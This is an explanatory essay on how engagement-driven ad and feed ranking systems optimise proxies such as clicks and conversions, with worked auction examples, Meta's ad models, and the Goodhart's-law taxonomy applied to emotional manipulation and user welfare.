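# Proxy optimisation in engagement-driven advertising and the question of emotional manipulation

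## Advertising platforms, engagement and Goodhart's law

Engagement-driven advertising is the business model of most free social networks and video sites. The company that runs the service, called the platform, earns its money by selling advertising space. Machine-learning systems choose which posts and ads users see, largely by predicting engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time.

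These predictions stand in for things that are much harder to measure. An advertiser wants sales that the ad caused, and a user wants time that was worth spending. A *target* is what someone wants from the system, and a *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the system optimises instead. The worry about emotional manipulation arises because the two can differ. If people click more readily on certain things when they are anxious, angry or lonely, a system that optimises for clicks may show them those things at those moments, without anyone at the company having planned it.

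### Users, advertisers and platforms

Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, identifies four players in this market: advertisers selling products, publishers that host their ads, intermediaries that broker between the two, and users who see the ads. On the largest platforms, one company both hosts and brokers the ads, which leaves three players: the advertiser, the platform and the user.

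Users come to a platform for news of friends, entertainment or answers to questions. Success for them is *user welfare*, meaning how well a person's life goes, or what the person would choose on reflection, as opposed to what they do in the moment. Most people know the feeling of wasting an evening on their phone, but they can't measure it and have few ways to report it. The platform only has data on what they did and, occasionally, their answer to a survey question.

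An advertiser's report shows how many sales followed an ad, but not how many the ad caused. Suppose a tent maker pays for an ad that appears 10,000 times and draws 200 clicks. Its click-through rate (CTR), clicks divided by showings, is 2 per cent. Ten of the people who clicked go on to buy a tent. Advertisers call a purchase, a sign-up or any other action they are paying for beyond the click a *conversion*, so the report shows ten conversions. If six of those buyers would have found the shop and bought the same tent anyway, the ad caused only four sales. The advertiser can't work this out from the report, because it doesn't show what the same people would have done without the ad.

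The platform wants revenue, both this quarter and ten years from now. It sees far more than the other two parties because it records taps and pauses inside the app and, through tracking code on other companies' websites, much of what users do elsewhere. It cannot see ten years ahead, but weekly usage figures are available immediately, and people inside the company have reasons to watch them. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, a report by a working group of academics and industry specialists, observe that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and that investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers.

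### Feed ranking and ad ranking

Platforms use two systems to choose what users see, and public debate often conflates them. *Feed ranking* orders the unpaid posts and videos, while *ad ranking* chooses which paid ad fills a slot among them. The platform uses the feed to hold users' attention and sells that attention to advertisers through ad ranking.

When someone opens a photo and video app, the platform may have billions of items it could show them. Moehring and colleagues describe the usual procedure for choosing among them. The platform removes items that break its rules, then runs a quick, rough search for candidates that might interest the user. A ranking model scores each candidate, and a final pass adjusts the order, for example to keep one account from filling the whole screen.

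In the traditional design the score is a weighted sum of predictions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

P(like) is the estimated probability that the user will like the item, and the platform sets the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that a like counts 1 and a comment counts 5. Her cousin's holiday photos have a 30 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a comment, so they score 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. A neighbour's furious post about parking has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 12 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 and ranks above the photos. If a comment also counted 1, the photos would rank higher, with 0.32 against 0.17.

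A user looks at her cousin's photos, comments on a quarrel about parking, and scrolls on until she reaches an ad slot. The ad-ranking system estimates how likely she is to click on each eligible ad, or to buy, and an auction combines that estimate with each advertiser's bid. A tent maker wins the slot and, depending on its contract, pays the platform when the ad appears, when she clicks, or when she buys. Nobody pays the platform to show the photos or the quarrel, but they help it earn money by keeping her scrolling until she reaches the ad.

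Time in the app also produces data that improves ad targeting, which gives the platform another reason to keep users there. Moehring and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing cycle. Platforms have disclosed a fair amount about how they rank posts in their feeds. According to Moehring and colleagues, TikTok's two key metrics are retention and time spent, X scores posts on predicted likes, reposts and replies, and Facebook and Instagram predict how likely users are to tap, watch and otherwise respond.

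Claims about feed ranking and ad delivery need separate evidence. A study that finds more anger in an engagement-ranked feed does not show how ads are matched to buyers, and the feed's effects would still be unknown if an ad system were proven to target vulnerable people. The two systems' goals sometimes conflict, because clicking an ad often takes the user out of the feed and too many ads may drive people away. But both systems use much the same method of prediction.

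### Learning from logged behaviour

Each time a platform shows a user an item, it logs facts about the user, the item and the moment, such as past clicks, topic and time of day, along with what the user did next. For click prediction, the outcome is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not.

The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It takes the facts in one line of the log and produces a probability of a click. A training program compares this probability with the logged outcome and computes a penalty, typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model put the chance of a click at 2 per cent and the user clicked, the penalty is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. At 10 per cent it would have been about 2.3. The program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this for millions or billions of lines. After training, the formula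 gives usable probabilities even for pairings of person and item that never occurred in the log.

Some platforms train a neural network, a large formula of this kind, to produce the whole ranking score. In the version Moehring and colleagues describe, the platform assigns a value to each type of behaviour, such as a like or a follow, and the network learns to predict how much value an item will yield when a given user sees it.

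This procedure can make a model respond to emotional cues without any explicit reference to emotion. Suppose that thumbnails with a crying face draw clicks from 3 per cent of viewers, and otherwise similar thumbnails from 2 per cent. Training will raise the model's estimates for whatever distinguishes the crying faces, whether that is a pattern of pixels, a word in the title or the name of an account that posts many of them. The model can also learn from users' behaviour. Suppose someone opens the app at three in the morning and watches four videos about break-ups. If people with similar activity click more often on ads for dating apps, the estimates for those ads go up and the ads appear more often, even though no engineer has labelled these users "lonely". Engineers can also supply emotional information directly. Moehring and colleagues include sentiment among the content properties that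 a ranking system can take as input.

This shows only that a ranking system can come to use emotional cues. Training favours whatever content draws the most clicks, whether or not it is emotional. Whether a particular system uses emotional cues therefore depends on whether they predict clicks, and on how much they improve the predictions the model can already make from features such as price and subject.

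The log is also biased because it contains only responses to what earlier versions of the system showed, and more data of the same kind will not correct this. Hildebrandt argues that a system tuned to lucrative preferences helps to produce the preferences it later detects. After commenting on one quarrel, the woman on the bus may see more quarrels, comment on a few, and build up the record of a person who likes them.

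### Three versions of one law

A ranking can serve people badly even when the model behind it predicts clicks accurately, because the ranking selects the items with the highest estimates out of thousands. The usual name for this risk is *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the money supply, which looked more manageable. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July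 1975, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". This paper was the first to mention the law, according to a bibliography by the Reserve Bank of Australia. Goodhart meant it as a throwaway line, and by his own account it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She drew on Keith Hoskin's 1996 work on accountability. Her "target" is the figure that people have to hit, so it corresponds to the proxy, not to the thing the proxy stands for.

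Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had proposed a similar law. He argued that the more weight decision-makers put on a social statistic, the stronger the pressure on people to corrupt it, and the more the statistic will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana, where teaching contractors who were paid according to the rise in their pupils' test scores taught the answers to the test.

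Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks Campbell probably had the idea first, but distinguishes the two versions. Campbell saw participants exploiting a metric, while Goodhart saw a statistical inference fail because the rules had changed. Goodhart's version doesn't require anyone to cheat, whereas Campbell's depends on people responding to the metric. Campbell's also includes a harm that Goodhart's sentence leaves out, since the Texarkana pupils lost teaching as well as a fair test. Strathern's sentence is the broadest of the three, and the least cautious because it drops Goodhart's "tend to".

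Both Goodhart's and Campbell's patterns could occur on an advertising platform. Clicks may be a fair sign of interest when friends or editors choose the posts, but a poorer one once a ranking system searches thousands of items for whatever draws clicks. That would fit Goodhart's description of a statistical relationship that breaks down under pressure. Creators and advertisers who work out what the ranking rewards and write to suit it behave more like the Texarkana contractors. The platform's own staff may also behave this way. Goodhart remarks in *Goodhart's law* that authorities who have set a target want to claim success and may tolerate manipulation that helps them do so. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms under the one name.

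Nearly fifty years after Goodhart stated his law in Sydney, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) modelled it formally. The paper lists predicting consumer behaviour from browsing history among the practices affected by the law. In the model, a statistician fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated past data and publishes it. People who want a high prediction can then alter their own data, at a cost. If an alteration of size *a* costs *ca*²/2 and the formula gives that variable a weight of β, a person's best alteration is β/*c*, which inflates the prediction by β²/*c*. Doubling the weight therefore quadruples the inflation. By loose analogy, a platform that gives comments more weight in ranking its feed should expect creators to try harder to attract them.

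In the same model, a statistician who knows the costs of manipulation can subtract the inflation in advance and predict as well as before, although people still waste effort on manipulation. A platform is unlikely to know those costs so exactly, but the result means that the collapse Goodhart described is a tendency that good design can sometimes offset.

### Divergence, manipulation and misalignment

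Hildebrandt argues that computing systems necessarily work with proxies and that no proxy can be identical to what it stands for, so designers can only look for better ones. Using clicks as a proxy therefore does not prove that a system is faulty. Anyone assessing a particular system has to ask whether its proxy diverges from the target, by how much, and whose target it is. For example, clicks could stop reflecting what users value and still predict revenue very well.

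Emotional manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by exploiting or inducing an emotional state and bypasses the person's own judgement. Proxy failure and manipulation can each occur without the other. An ad that collects idle clicks from people who never buy wastes the advertiser's money without manipulating anyone. An ad that frightens a sleepless man into buying a useless remedy may well be manipulative, even though the click led to a sale that the ad caused and the proxy therefore matched the advertiser's target.

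Misalignment is a system's pursuit of something other than what its *principal* wants. The principal is the party whose goals the system ought to serve, and on an advertising platform it could be the user, the advertiser, the platform or the public. Whether the sleepless man's case is misalignment depends on which of them is the principal. The system failed if it ought to serve him, but it worked if it ought to serve the seller of the remedy. Hildebrandt raises the same issue by asking of any "relevant" recommendation for whom it is relevant.

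## How an ad is scored and where the proxies enter

In the auction for an ad slot, which takes a fraction of a second, the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action. A proxy first enters the system when the platform chooses which action to predict.

### One auction, step by step

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published a good deal about its ad auction. Before any user arrives, the advertiser picks a goal and describes an audience, by age, location and interests or by supplying a list of customers' email addresses. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a page for software developers, lists goals including link clicks, visits to the advertiser's web page, app installs, conversions and video views. Facebook then looks within the audience for people likely to take the chosen action. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), a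 study of Facebook's ad delivery, explains that the advertiser can set a budget and let Facebook bid on its behalf instead of naming a price for each auction.

When a slot opens, the platform first narrows the set of candidate ads. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) points out that there are too many campaigns and requests for a large neural network to score every ad for every slot. A model that needs less compute therefore draws up a shortlist, a step engineers call retrieval. An ad that misses the shortlist can't win the slot, however highly the large network would have scored it.

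According to *LLaTTE*, a paper by Meta engineers (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the full ranking model then uses information about the user, the ad, their past interactions and the current context to predict the probability of each type of action, such as a click or a conversion. These probabilities, which are used in the auction, are more specific than Meta's (2024) statement, made when introducing its retrieval system Andromeda, that machine learning predicts which ads a person will find most interesting. They have to be calibrated, so that about 2 per cent of the showings given a 2 per cent chance of a click end in one, because Meta uses the same numbers to rank the ads and set the price.

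The auction combines the prediction with the bid:

score = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

Instagram names these three factors on a help page but doesn't say how they are combined. The multiplication and addition come from a trade blog, Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction*. The multiplication, at least, is long-standing practice. *An Adaptive Online Ad Auction Scoring Algorithm for Revenue Maximization* (2012) describes search engines that rank ads by bid times predicted click rate. This product is what the advertiser would pay per showing, on average, if it paid its full bid for every click. The quality term reflects feedback from people who view or hide the ad, and signs of low quality such as sensationalised language.

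Suppose two ads reach the auction, with invented figures for illustration. Ad A shows a tent and its price. Its maker bids $2 per click, and the model predicts a click rate of 1 per cent, so A scores 2 × 0.01 = 0.020. Ad B, from a rival shop, shows a ripped tent under the words "They heard a noise at 3 a.m." The shop bids only $1, but the predicted click rate is 3 per cent, so B scores 1 × 0.03 = 0.030 and wins with half the bid. If the platform recognises the teasing headline and deducts 0.005 for low quality, B still wins with 0.025.

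Now suppose the advertisers show the same ads to the same user but ask for purchases instead, each bidding $20 per purchase. Ten per cent of clicks on A end in a purchase, perhaps because the people who click have already seen the price, compared with 1 per cent of clicks on B. A's predicted purchase rate is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, which gives a score of 0.020. B's is 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, which gives 0.006, so A wins even before any deduction for quality.

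The winner usually pays less than its bid. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) describes Facebook's auction as a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays the minimum that would still have won. In the click auction, B has to match A's score of 0.020. Without the quality deduction, B would pay 0.020 ÷ 0.03, or about 67 cents a click. With the deduction, it pays 0.025 ÷ 0.03, or about 83 cents. The deduction therefore adds about 17 cents a click to the price of running the teasing headline, which the shop may be happy to pay. This pricing also gives advertisers a reason to write ads that draw clicks, because B's price would fall to 50 cents if its predicted click rate rose to 5 per cent.

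Finally, the platform logs the outcome. It records clicks directly but relies on a conversion pixel to detect purchases. The pixel is a small piece of code that the advertiser places on a page of its own site, such as the order confirmation, and it reports the event to Facebook when a customer loads that page. Instagram says its models predict better as more people view an ad, give feedback on it or go on to buy. Ad A lost the click auction, so it adds no such outcome to the log, and the next version of the model learns more about ads like B.

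Google sells the ads beside its search results in a similar way. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors: the bid, the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, minimum thresholds, the competition, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. Expected click rate is part of the quality assessment. As at Meta, a lower bid can win a better position at a lower price. The clearest difference is Google's use of thresholds, whereas in the formula for Meta's auction a high enough bid can outweigh a poor quality score. In Google's example, seven advertisers have scores of 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. With a minimum of 0, the last three do not appear, and with a minimum of 40 for the top of the page, only the first two appear there. Google also has the user's search terms, which often show what the person wants, while a social network mostly has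 to infer this from past behaviour.

### From a click to a benefit

Bidding for purchases favoured the more useful of the two ads, but a purchase is still some way from the end of the chain:

click → conversion → sale the ad caused → benefit for the buyer

A system can optimise something near the left of the chain and still fail further along.

Even "conversion" covers a wide range of events, because Facebook relies on advertisers to classify what their pixels record. Of the 1,673 outcomes that Gordon and colleagues examined from advertising experiments on Facebook, 24.4 per cent were purchases and 24.5 per cent were views of a product or page. Others included searches, additions to a shopping basket and registrations.

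The same study gives unusually good evidence on the next link, from conversions to sales the ad caused. Gordon and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, analysed 663 experiments that advertisers ran in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. In each, Facebook randomly divided the advertiser's audience into a test group, who could see the ad, and a control group, who could not. Whenever the ad won an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook showed the runner-up instead. The difference in outcomes between the groups therefore measures the campaign's effect.

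For purchases, registrations and app launches, the median lift was 5 per cent. At that lift, 105 people convert with the ad for every 100 who would have converted without it, so the ad causes about one in 21 of the recorded conversions. The median was 18 per cent for intermediate steps such as filling a basket, and 29 per cent for early ones such as viewing a page. These were large campaigns by advertisers who had chosen to run an experiment, so a small shop's results could be quite different.

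Gordon and colleagues then tried to recover the same effects without the control group, by comparing people who had seen the ad with similar people who had not. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, more than most advertisers could obtain. For purchases and the other late-stage outcomes, the median lift in the experiments was 5 per cent, but the better of their two statistical methods gave 24 per cent and the other gave 64 per cent. The main obstacle was that the ad system had selected who saw the ad partly by how likely they were to convert.

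In a hypothetical case, a man who already has a tent in his online basket has a 10 per cent chance of buying it if he sees an ad for it and a 9 per cent chance if he doesn't. A woman who has never heard of the shop has a 3 per cent chance with the ad and a 0.5 per cent chance without it. The ad raises his chance of buying by 1 percentage point and hers by 2.5. But the auction scores the ad on the probability of a purchase after it is seen, so the ad scores more than three times as high in his feed as in hers, and the tent maker's budget tends to be spent on him.

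The last link is the hardest to observe. The woman may love the tent, or it may leak on the first night. The platform learns something when people hide an ad or complain about it, and the quality term makes some use of this. But the platform doesn't routinely record whether buyers are glad of a purchase a month later.

Data become scarcer at every link. If the platform shows ad A a million times, it logs about 10,000 clicks and 1,000 purchases. At a lift of 5 per cent, the ad caused about 48 of those purchases, but nobody can tell which ones, because that would require knowing what each buyer would have done without the ad. A prediction model needs an outcome for each showing, whereas experiments measure the ad's effect only as an average over a group. The median experiment in the study by Gordon and colleagues ran for 30 days and covered more than seven million people.

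A click also comes sooner, within seconds of the ad, while a purchase may take days and regret may take months. A platform that waited for these later outcomes would be choosing today's ads with a model trained on outdated customer behaviour.

A test by Xiong and colleagues shows that these practical constraints matter even in a system that predicts conversions. They gave their model 1,000 past events for each user and varied the mix of ad views and conversions. An even mix gave the most accurate predictions. Conversions alone did worse, because they are so rare that 1,000 of them go back to interests the user may no longer have. Views are more recent but less informative, and views alone did worst.

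### Clicks, dwell time and watch time

A post in a feed usually doesn't lead to a purchase, so a platform that distrusts clicks needs another sign that the user got something out of the post. Platforms have usually used time spent.

*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how early recommender systems often showed people whatever they were most likely to click, which rewarded catchy titles whether or not the article was any good. Yahoo and Facebook, among others, responded by using dwell time, the time a user stays on an item before moving on. Suppose one headline draws clicks from 10 per cent of viewers, who leave after 5 seconds, and another draws clicks from 4 per cent, who stay for 90 seconds. The first gets more clicks, but the second has a higher expected dwell time per showing, at 0.04 × 90 = 3.6 seconds compared with 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 seconds.

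Online video had the same problem, because a misleading thumbnail could get a view from someone who stopped watching at once. In 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time, the minutes people spend watching, over the number of views. This penalised misleading thumbnails but skewed the measure towards long videos. A viewer who abandons a 20-minute video after three minutes contributes more watch time than one who happily watches a one-minute clip to the end.

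Neither measure shows why someone stayed, since absorption, worry and an inability to stop can all produce the same number of minutes. Stray and colleagues warn that switching from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but could increase addiction, which is harder to quantify. The platform sells ads against time in the app, so the switch brought the measure closer to the platform's revenue, but not necessarily to what users wanted.

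Platforms have tried other corrections. Facebook used the ratio of clicks to shares to suppress clickbait, and later trained a model on examples that people had labelled. In 2018 it gave more weight to comments and reactions. Stray and colleagues report that models trained on human labels work better against clickbait than hand-designed measures. They criticise companies for dealing with such problems one at a time, often after the problems have become widespread, and say that designers tend to address the problems most visible to themselves.

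### Meta's ad models in 2025 and 2026

The auction formula is simple, and most of the recent engineering has gone into the estimated action rate. In 2025 Meta launched GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model. Despite its name, GEM predicts clicks and conversions, and separate language models write ads. GEM is a foundation model, a large model, trained on broad data, that other models can build on. Meta transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller models, partly by training them to reproduce its predictions. By August 2026 GEM had trillions of adjustable parameters, and within twelve months Meta had quadrupled the computing power used to train it.

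GEM learns from responses to ads and from organic behaviour, meaning what people do with unpaid posts. It uses organic behaviour partly because clicks and conversions on ads are, in Meta's words, "very sparse", while responses to unpaid posts are far more plentiful.

LLaTTE, built by Xiong and colleagues, is a core part of GEM. It treats a person's past actions as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. Reading thousands of actions during a live auction would take too long, so Meta uses two models. A large model reads the long history in advance, usually after the user makes a purchase or other conversion, and compresses it into 2,048 numbers. When an ad slot opens, a smaller model combines these numbers with the user's recent actions and the candidate ad. The part of the large model that reads the history uses more than 45 times as much computation as the corresponding part of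 the smaller model.

Xiong and colleagues found that prediction error falls along a regular curve, called a scaling law, as computing increases:

change in error = −α × log₁₀(computing) + β

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, so each tenfold increase in computing brings the same further reduction in error. The error measure is the model's average penalty on the logged outcomes, divided by the penalty for always predicting the average rate. Longer user histories gave the steepest improvement. In August 2026, Meta reported "no signs of saturation" in the curve.

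The law held much better when the model received information about the content of the ads and posts. Going from one layer to four reduced the error by 0.07 per cent when the model received only the items' identification numbers, and by about 0.12 per cent when it also received numerical summaries of their text and images. These summaries could reflect emotional tone as well as subject matter, though Xiong and colleagues did not test for this.

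The full system cut prediction error by only about 0.25 per cent, but in tests on Facebook it raised conversions by 4.3 per cent, which Xiong and colleagues value at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model, introduced on Instagram in late 2025, goes further by running a model with about a trillion adjustable numbers in the live auction. It responds in roughly a tenth of a second, partly because it processes the user's history once per request instead of once per candidate ad.

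| System | Where | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 | Instagram | Conversions +5% |
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 | Facebook Feed | Conversions +3% |
| Adaptive Ranking Model, since late 2025 | Instagram, targeted users | Conversions +3%, click-through rate +5% |
| LLaTTE, January 2026 paper | Facebook Feed and Reels | Conversions +4.3% |
| Sequence models and other improvements, cumulative to August 2026 | Instagram | Conversions +6% |
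| Sequence models and other improvements, cumulative to August 2026 | Facebook | Conversions +3%, ad clicks +3.5% |

These figures overlap, so adding them up would count some gains twice. Each measures prediction error, clicks, conversions or revenue. Meta describes the ads that GEM selects as more aligned with people's preferences, but it reports only conversions as evidence. It doesn't report whether buyers kept what they bought or were glad of it, or whether the gains came disproportionately from people who were anxious or short of money.

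Even for advertisers, what the gains mean depends on how Meta counted purchases. If it compared all purchases by two randomly chosen groups, one with the new model and one without, the additional purchases were real extra sales. If it counted only purchases that followed an ad, a model could raise the total by finding more people who were already likely to buy, like the man with the tent in his basket. The published accounts give percentages but don't make clear which method Meta used. The scaling law doesn't resolve this either, because it describes how well a model predicts the logged action, not what that action is worth to the advertiser or the buyer.

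Meta expects GEM to lead to "a unified engagement model that can intelligently rank both organic content and ads". On an earnings call in October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that three giant models run Facebook, Instagram and ad recommendations, and that the company was working to combine them into one (Meta, 2025). A cue that a shared model learns from the feed, including one that depends on a user's mood, would also be available for choosing ads, even if the model predicts likes, viewing time and purchases separately and the platform scores posts and ads by different formulas.

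## Four ways the proxy can part from its target

The more accurately a model predicts clicks or conversions, the better a platform can select the ads that will produce the most of them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which such selection can separate a proxy from its target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They define a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". An ad can therefore disappoint the person who clicks on it without any Goodhart effect if that person's satisfaction was never the goal.

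### Regressional: selecting for luck

*Regressional* Goodhart arises because choosing the item with the highest score selects for measurement error as well as for value. Suppose that each ad's score is

score = value + noise

Value is what the advertiser wants, and noise is everything else that affects the score, such as accidental taps or a lucky first day. In this model, value and noise are independent, so neither helps predict the other, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The platform picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 ads.

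The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average. If value and noise each have variance 1, the score has variance 2, so the winner scores about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6. Value accounts for half the variance and, on average, half the winner's score, or about 2.3. If the noise instead has variance 4, the score has variance 5 and the winner scores about 3.24 × √5 ≈ 7.2. Value then accounts for only a fifth of the winner's score on average, or about 1.4.

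| Variance of the noise | Winner's score | Winner's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

A noisier measure produces a more impressive winning score and a worse winning ad, though still one that is well above average.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, suggests that this type is the easiest to beat, using Bayesian statistics. The platform can pull each score towards the average, pulling less reliable scores harder. Suppose a new tent ad has 3 clicks from 50 showings (6 per cent) and an established one has 4,000 from 100,000 (4 per cent). If ads typically get 2 per cent and the platform gives that average the weight of 500 showings, its estimates become 2.4 and 4.0 per cent, and the established ad wins. This works for clicks because the platform records them, but it has hardly any data on the buyer's benefit,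 so it can't correct the gap between clicks and benefit in the same way.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional type the most fundamental of the four because it affects every imperfect measure. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, leans towards leaving it out of Goodhart's law, on the grounds that the law is about things going unexpectedly wrong, while some error is inevitable.

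Normal noise also makes the example mild, because enormous errors almost never occur. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as a power law, a few errors are many times larger than the typical one. Suppose the score equals the value for 990 of the ads, but the other ten sit so close to a button that accidental taps add anything from 10 to 1,000 points. One of these ten will win, usually the one with the most accidental taps, and its expected value is about 0, the same as that of an ad picked at random.

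El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse mathematically what happens when candidates are selected by a noisy score. When value has an upper limit and the noise in the score follows a power law, stricter selection first raises the expected value of the chosen candidates and then lowers it, until they are no better than unselected ones. They roughly estimate that selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent of candidates can be counterproductive even if score and value have a correlation of 0.99. An ad auction is much more selective than this, since it picks one candidate from thousands.

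El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a recommender and its users could produce heavy tails. In their simulation, a user's tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown, and the designer underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designer's estimate of satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Yet the algorithm with the highest estimate achieved a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best algorithm achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that choosing the algorithm with the highest estimate can give a poor result even when the correlation is high.

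### Extremal: beyond the familiar range

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values at which its old relationship with the target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant say this can happen either because the relationship was a simplification that was accurate only within the observed range, or because the world works differently outside that range. Among ads with click rates between 1 and 3 per cent, a higher rate may well reflect greater interest. A rate of 30 per cent is more likely to come from a misleading design, such as an ad that looks like a play button, than from ten times as much interest.

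*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how pushing an objective to an extreme can turn out badly when the objective leaves out something that matters. In one example, the designer of a recommender cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of these four attributes. Attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the attributes' squares can't exceed 100. The proxy contains only ad revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is costly to measure. It leaves out diversity, which is also costly to measure, and community well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

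Suppose the system starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement quality, and about 6.8 each for diversity and well-being, so total utility is 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the two attributes in the proxy, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. After that, any further increase in the proxy lowers utility. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are at 0, and utility is 14.1, lower than at the start. Someone who stopped checking after the early gains would conclude that the proxy worked.

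The general theorem is harsher. Name any level of utility, however low. If the proxy omits at least one attribute, optimising it completely will eventually push utility to that level or below, whichever attributes the proxy contains and whatever method the system uses. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy with every attribute it contains.
- A resource constraint prevents all the attributes from rising together.
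- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.
- The system optimises a fixed proxy all the way.

Advertising systems plausibly meet the first three. People have limited attention and money, and a person's sleep, savings and peace of mind don't appear in a bid multiplied by an action rate. The fourth is less certain. The harm from buying a bad tent is limited to its price and a wet night, and a user can close the app. But years of lost sleep or mounting debt could do far more damage.

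The last assumption fails because a ranking system can choose only from the items people have made, its predictions are imperfect, and companies do change their proxies, as YouTube did in 2012. The theorem therefore describes where unchecked optimisation would end, but we can't tell from it whether a particular platform is still rising from 17.6 to 20 or already falling.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a designer who keeps revising an incomplete proxy can guarantee improvement. At each revision, the proxy must include the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they use. The system must sacrifice omitted attributes only where doing so raises the proxy's value, and must change the world slowly compared with the pace of revision. These conditions are hard for a platform to meet, since the designer has to know which attributes matter most, including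 those that nobody measures well.

A proxy can also omit how much people like something. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), a platform recommends two items at each visit, and engagement records only whether the user picks one. Everyone quite likes the popular items. A minority loves the niche items, and everyone else dislikes them. If the minority is small enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing a niche item. With the paper's figures, users offered only popular items already pick something on about 84 per cent of visits, which leaves little room for engagement to rise, even though the minority could enjoy their recommendations vastly more.

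Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that shows one item of each type and drops the niche items for users who don't seem to want them. For a platform that values each visit at 99 per cent of the one before, engagement falls by 0.12 per cent and users' utility rises by 53.4 per cent. For a platform that cares only about the current visit, engagement falls by 10.6 per cent and utility rises by 29.3 per cent. In this model, a patient platform could therefore make users much better off while losing almost no engagement.

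### Causal: clicks from people who would have bought anyway

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts to raise the proxy and the action changes how the proxy relates to the target. In the simplest form, someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher improves a class's results by altering the grades.

Something similar can happen in search advertising. A person who types "ebay" into a search engine probably intends to visit eBay, and that intention leads to a click and sometimes to a purchase. If eBay buys an ad above its free link, the person may click on the ad instead. eBay then gets more ad clicks, and more sales following those clicks, but its total sales stay the same.

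Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report a series of large field experiments at eBay that tested whether search ads caused purchases. Ads on searches for the brand's name had no measurable short-term benefit. Ads on other search terms did influence new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers whose purchases the ads didn't affect, so the average return was negative. Estimates made without experiments had put the returns several times higher. A little-known tent maker may gain more from search ads than eBay did, since fewer of its customers would have come anyway.

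The man with a tent already in his basket is a slightly different case. The system selected him because he intended to buy, and did not influence that intention. Manheim and Garrabrant class the neglect of such a shared cause as regressional or extremal when the system only selects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the models that score language models' answers, treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional type. Whichever classification is used, predicting more accurately who will buy solves neither problem, and the advertiser still needs an experiment.

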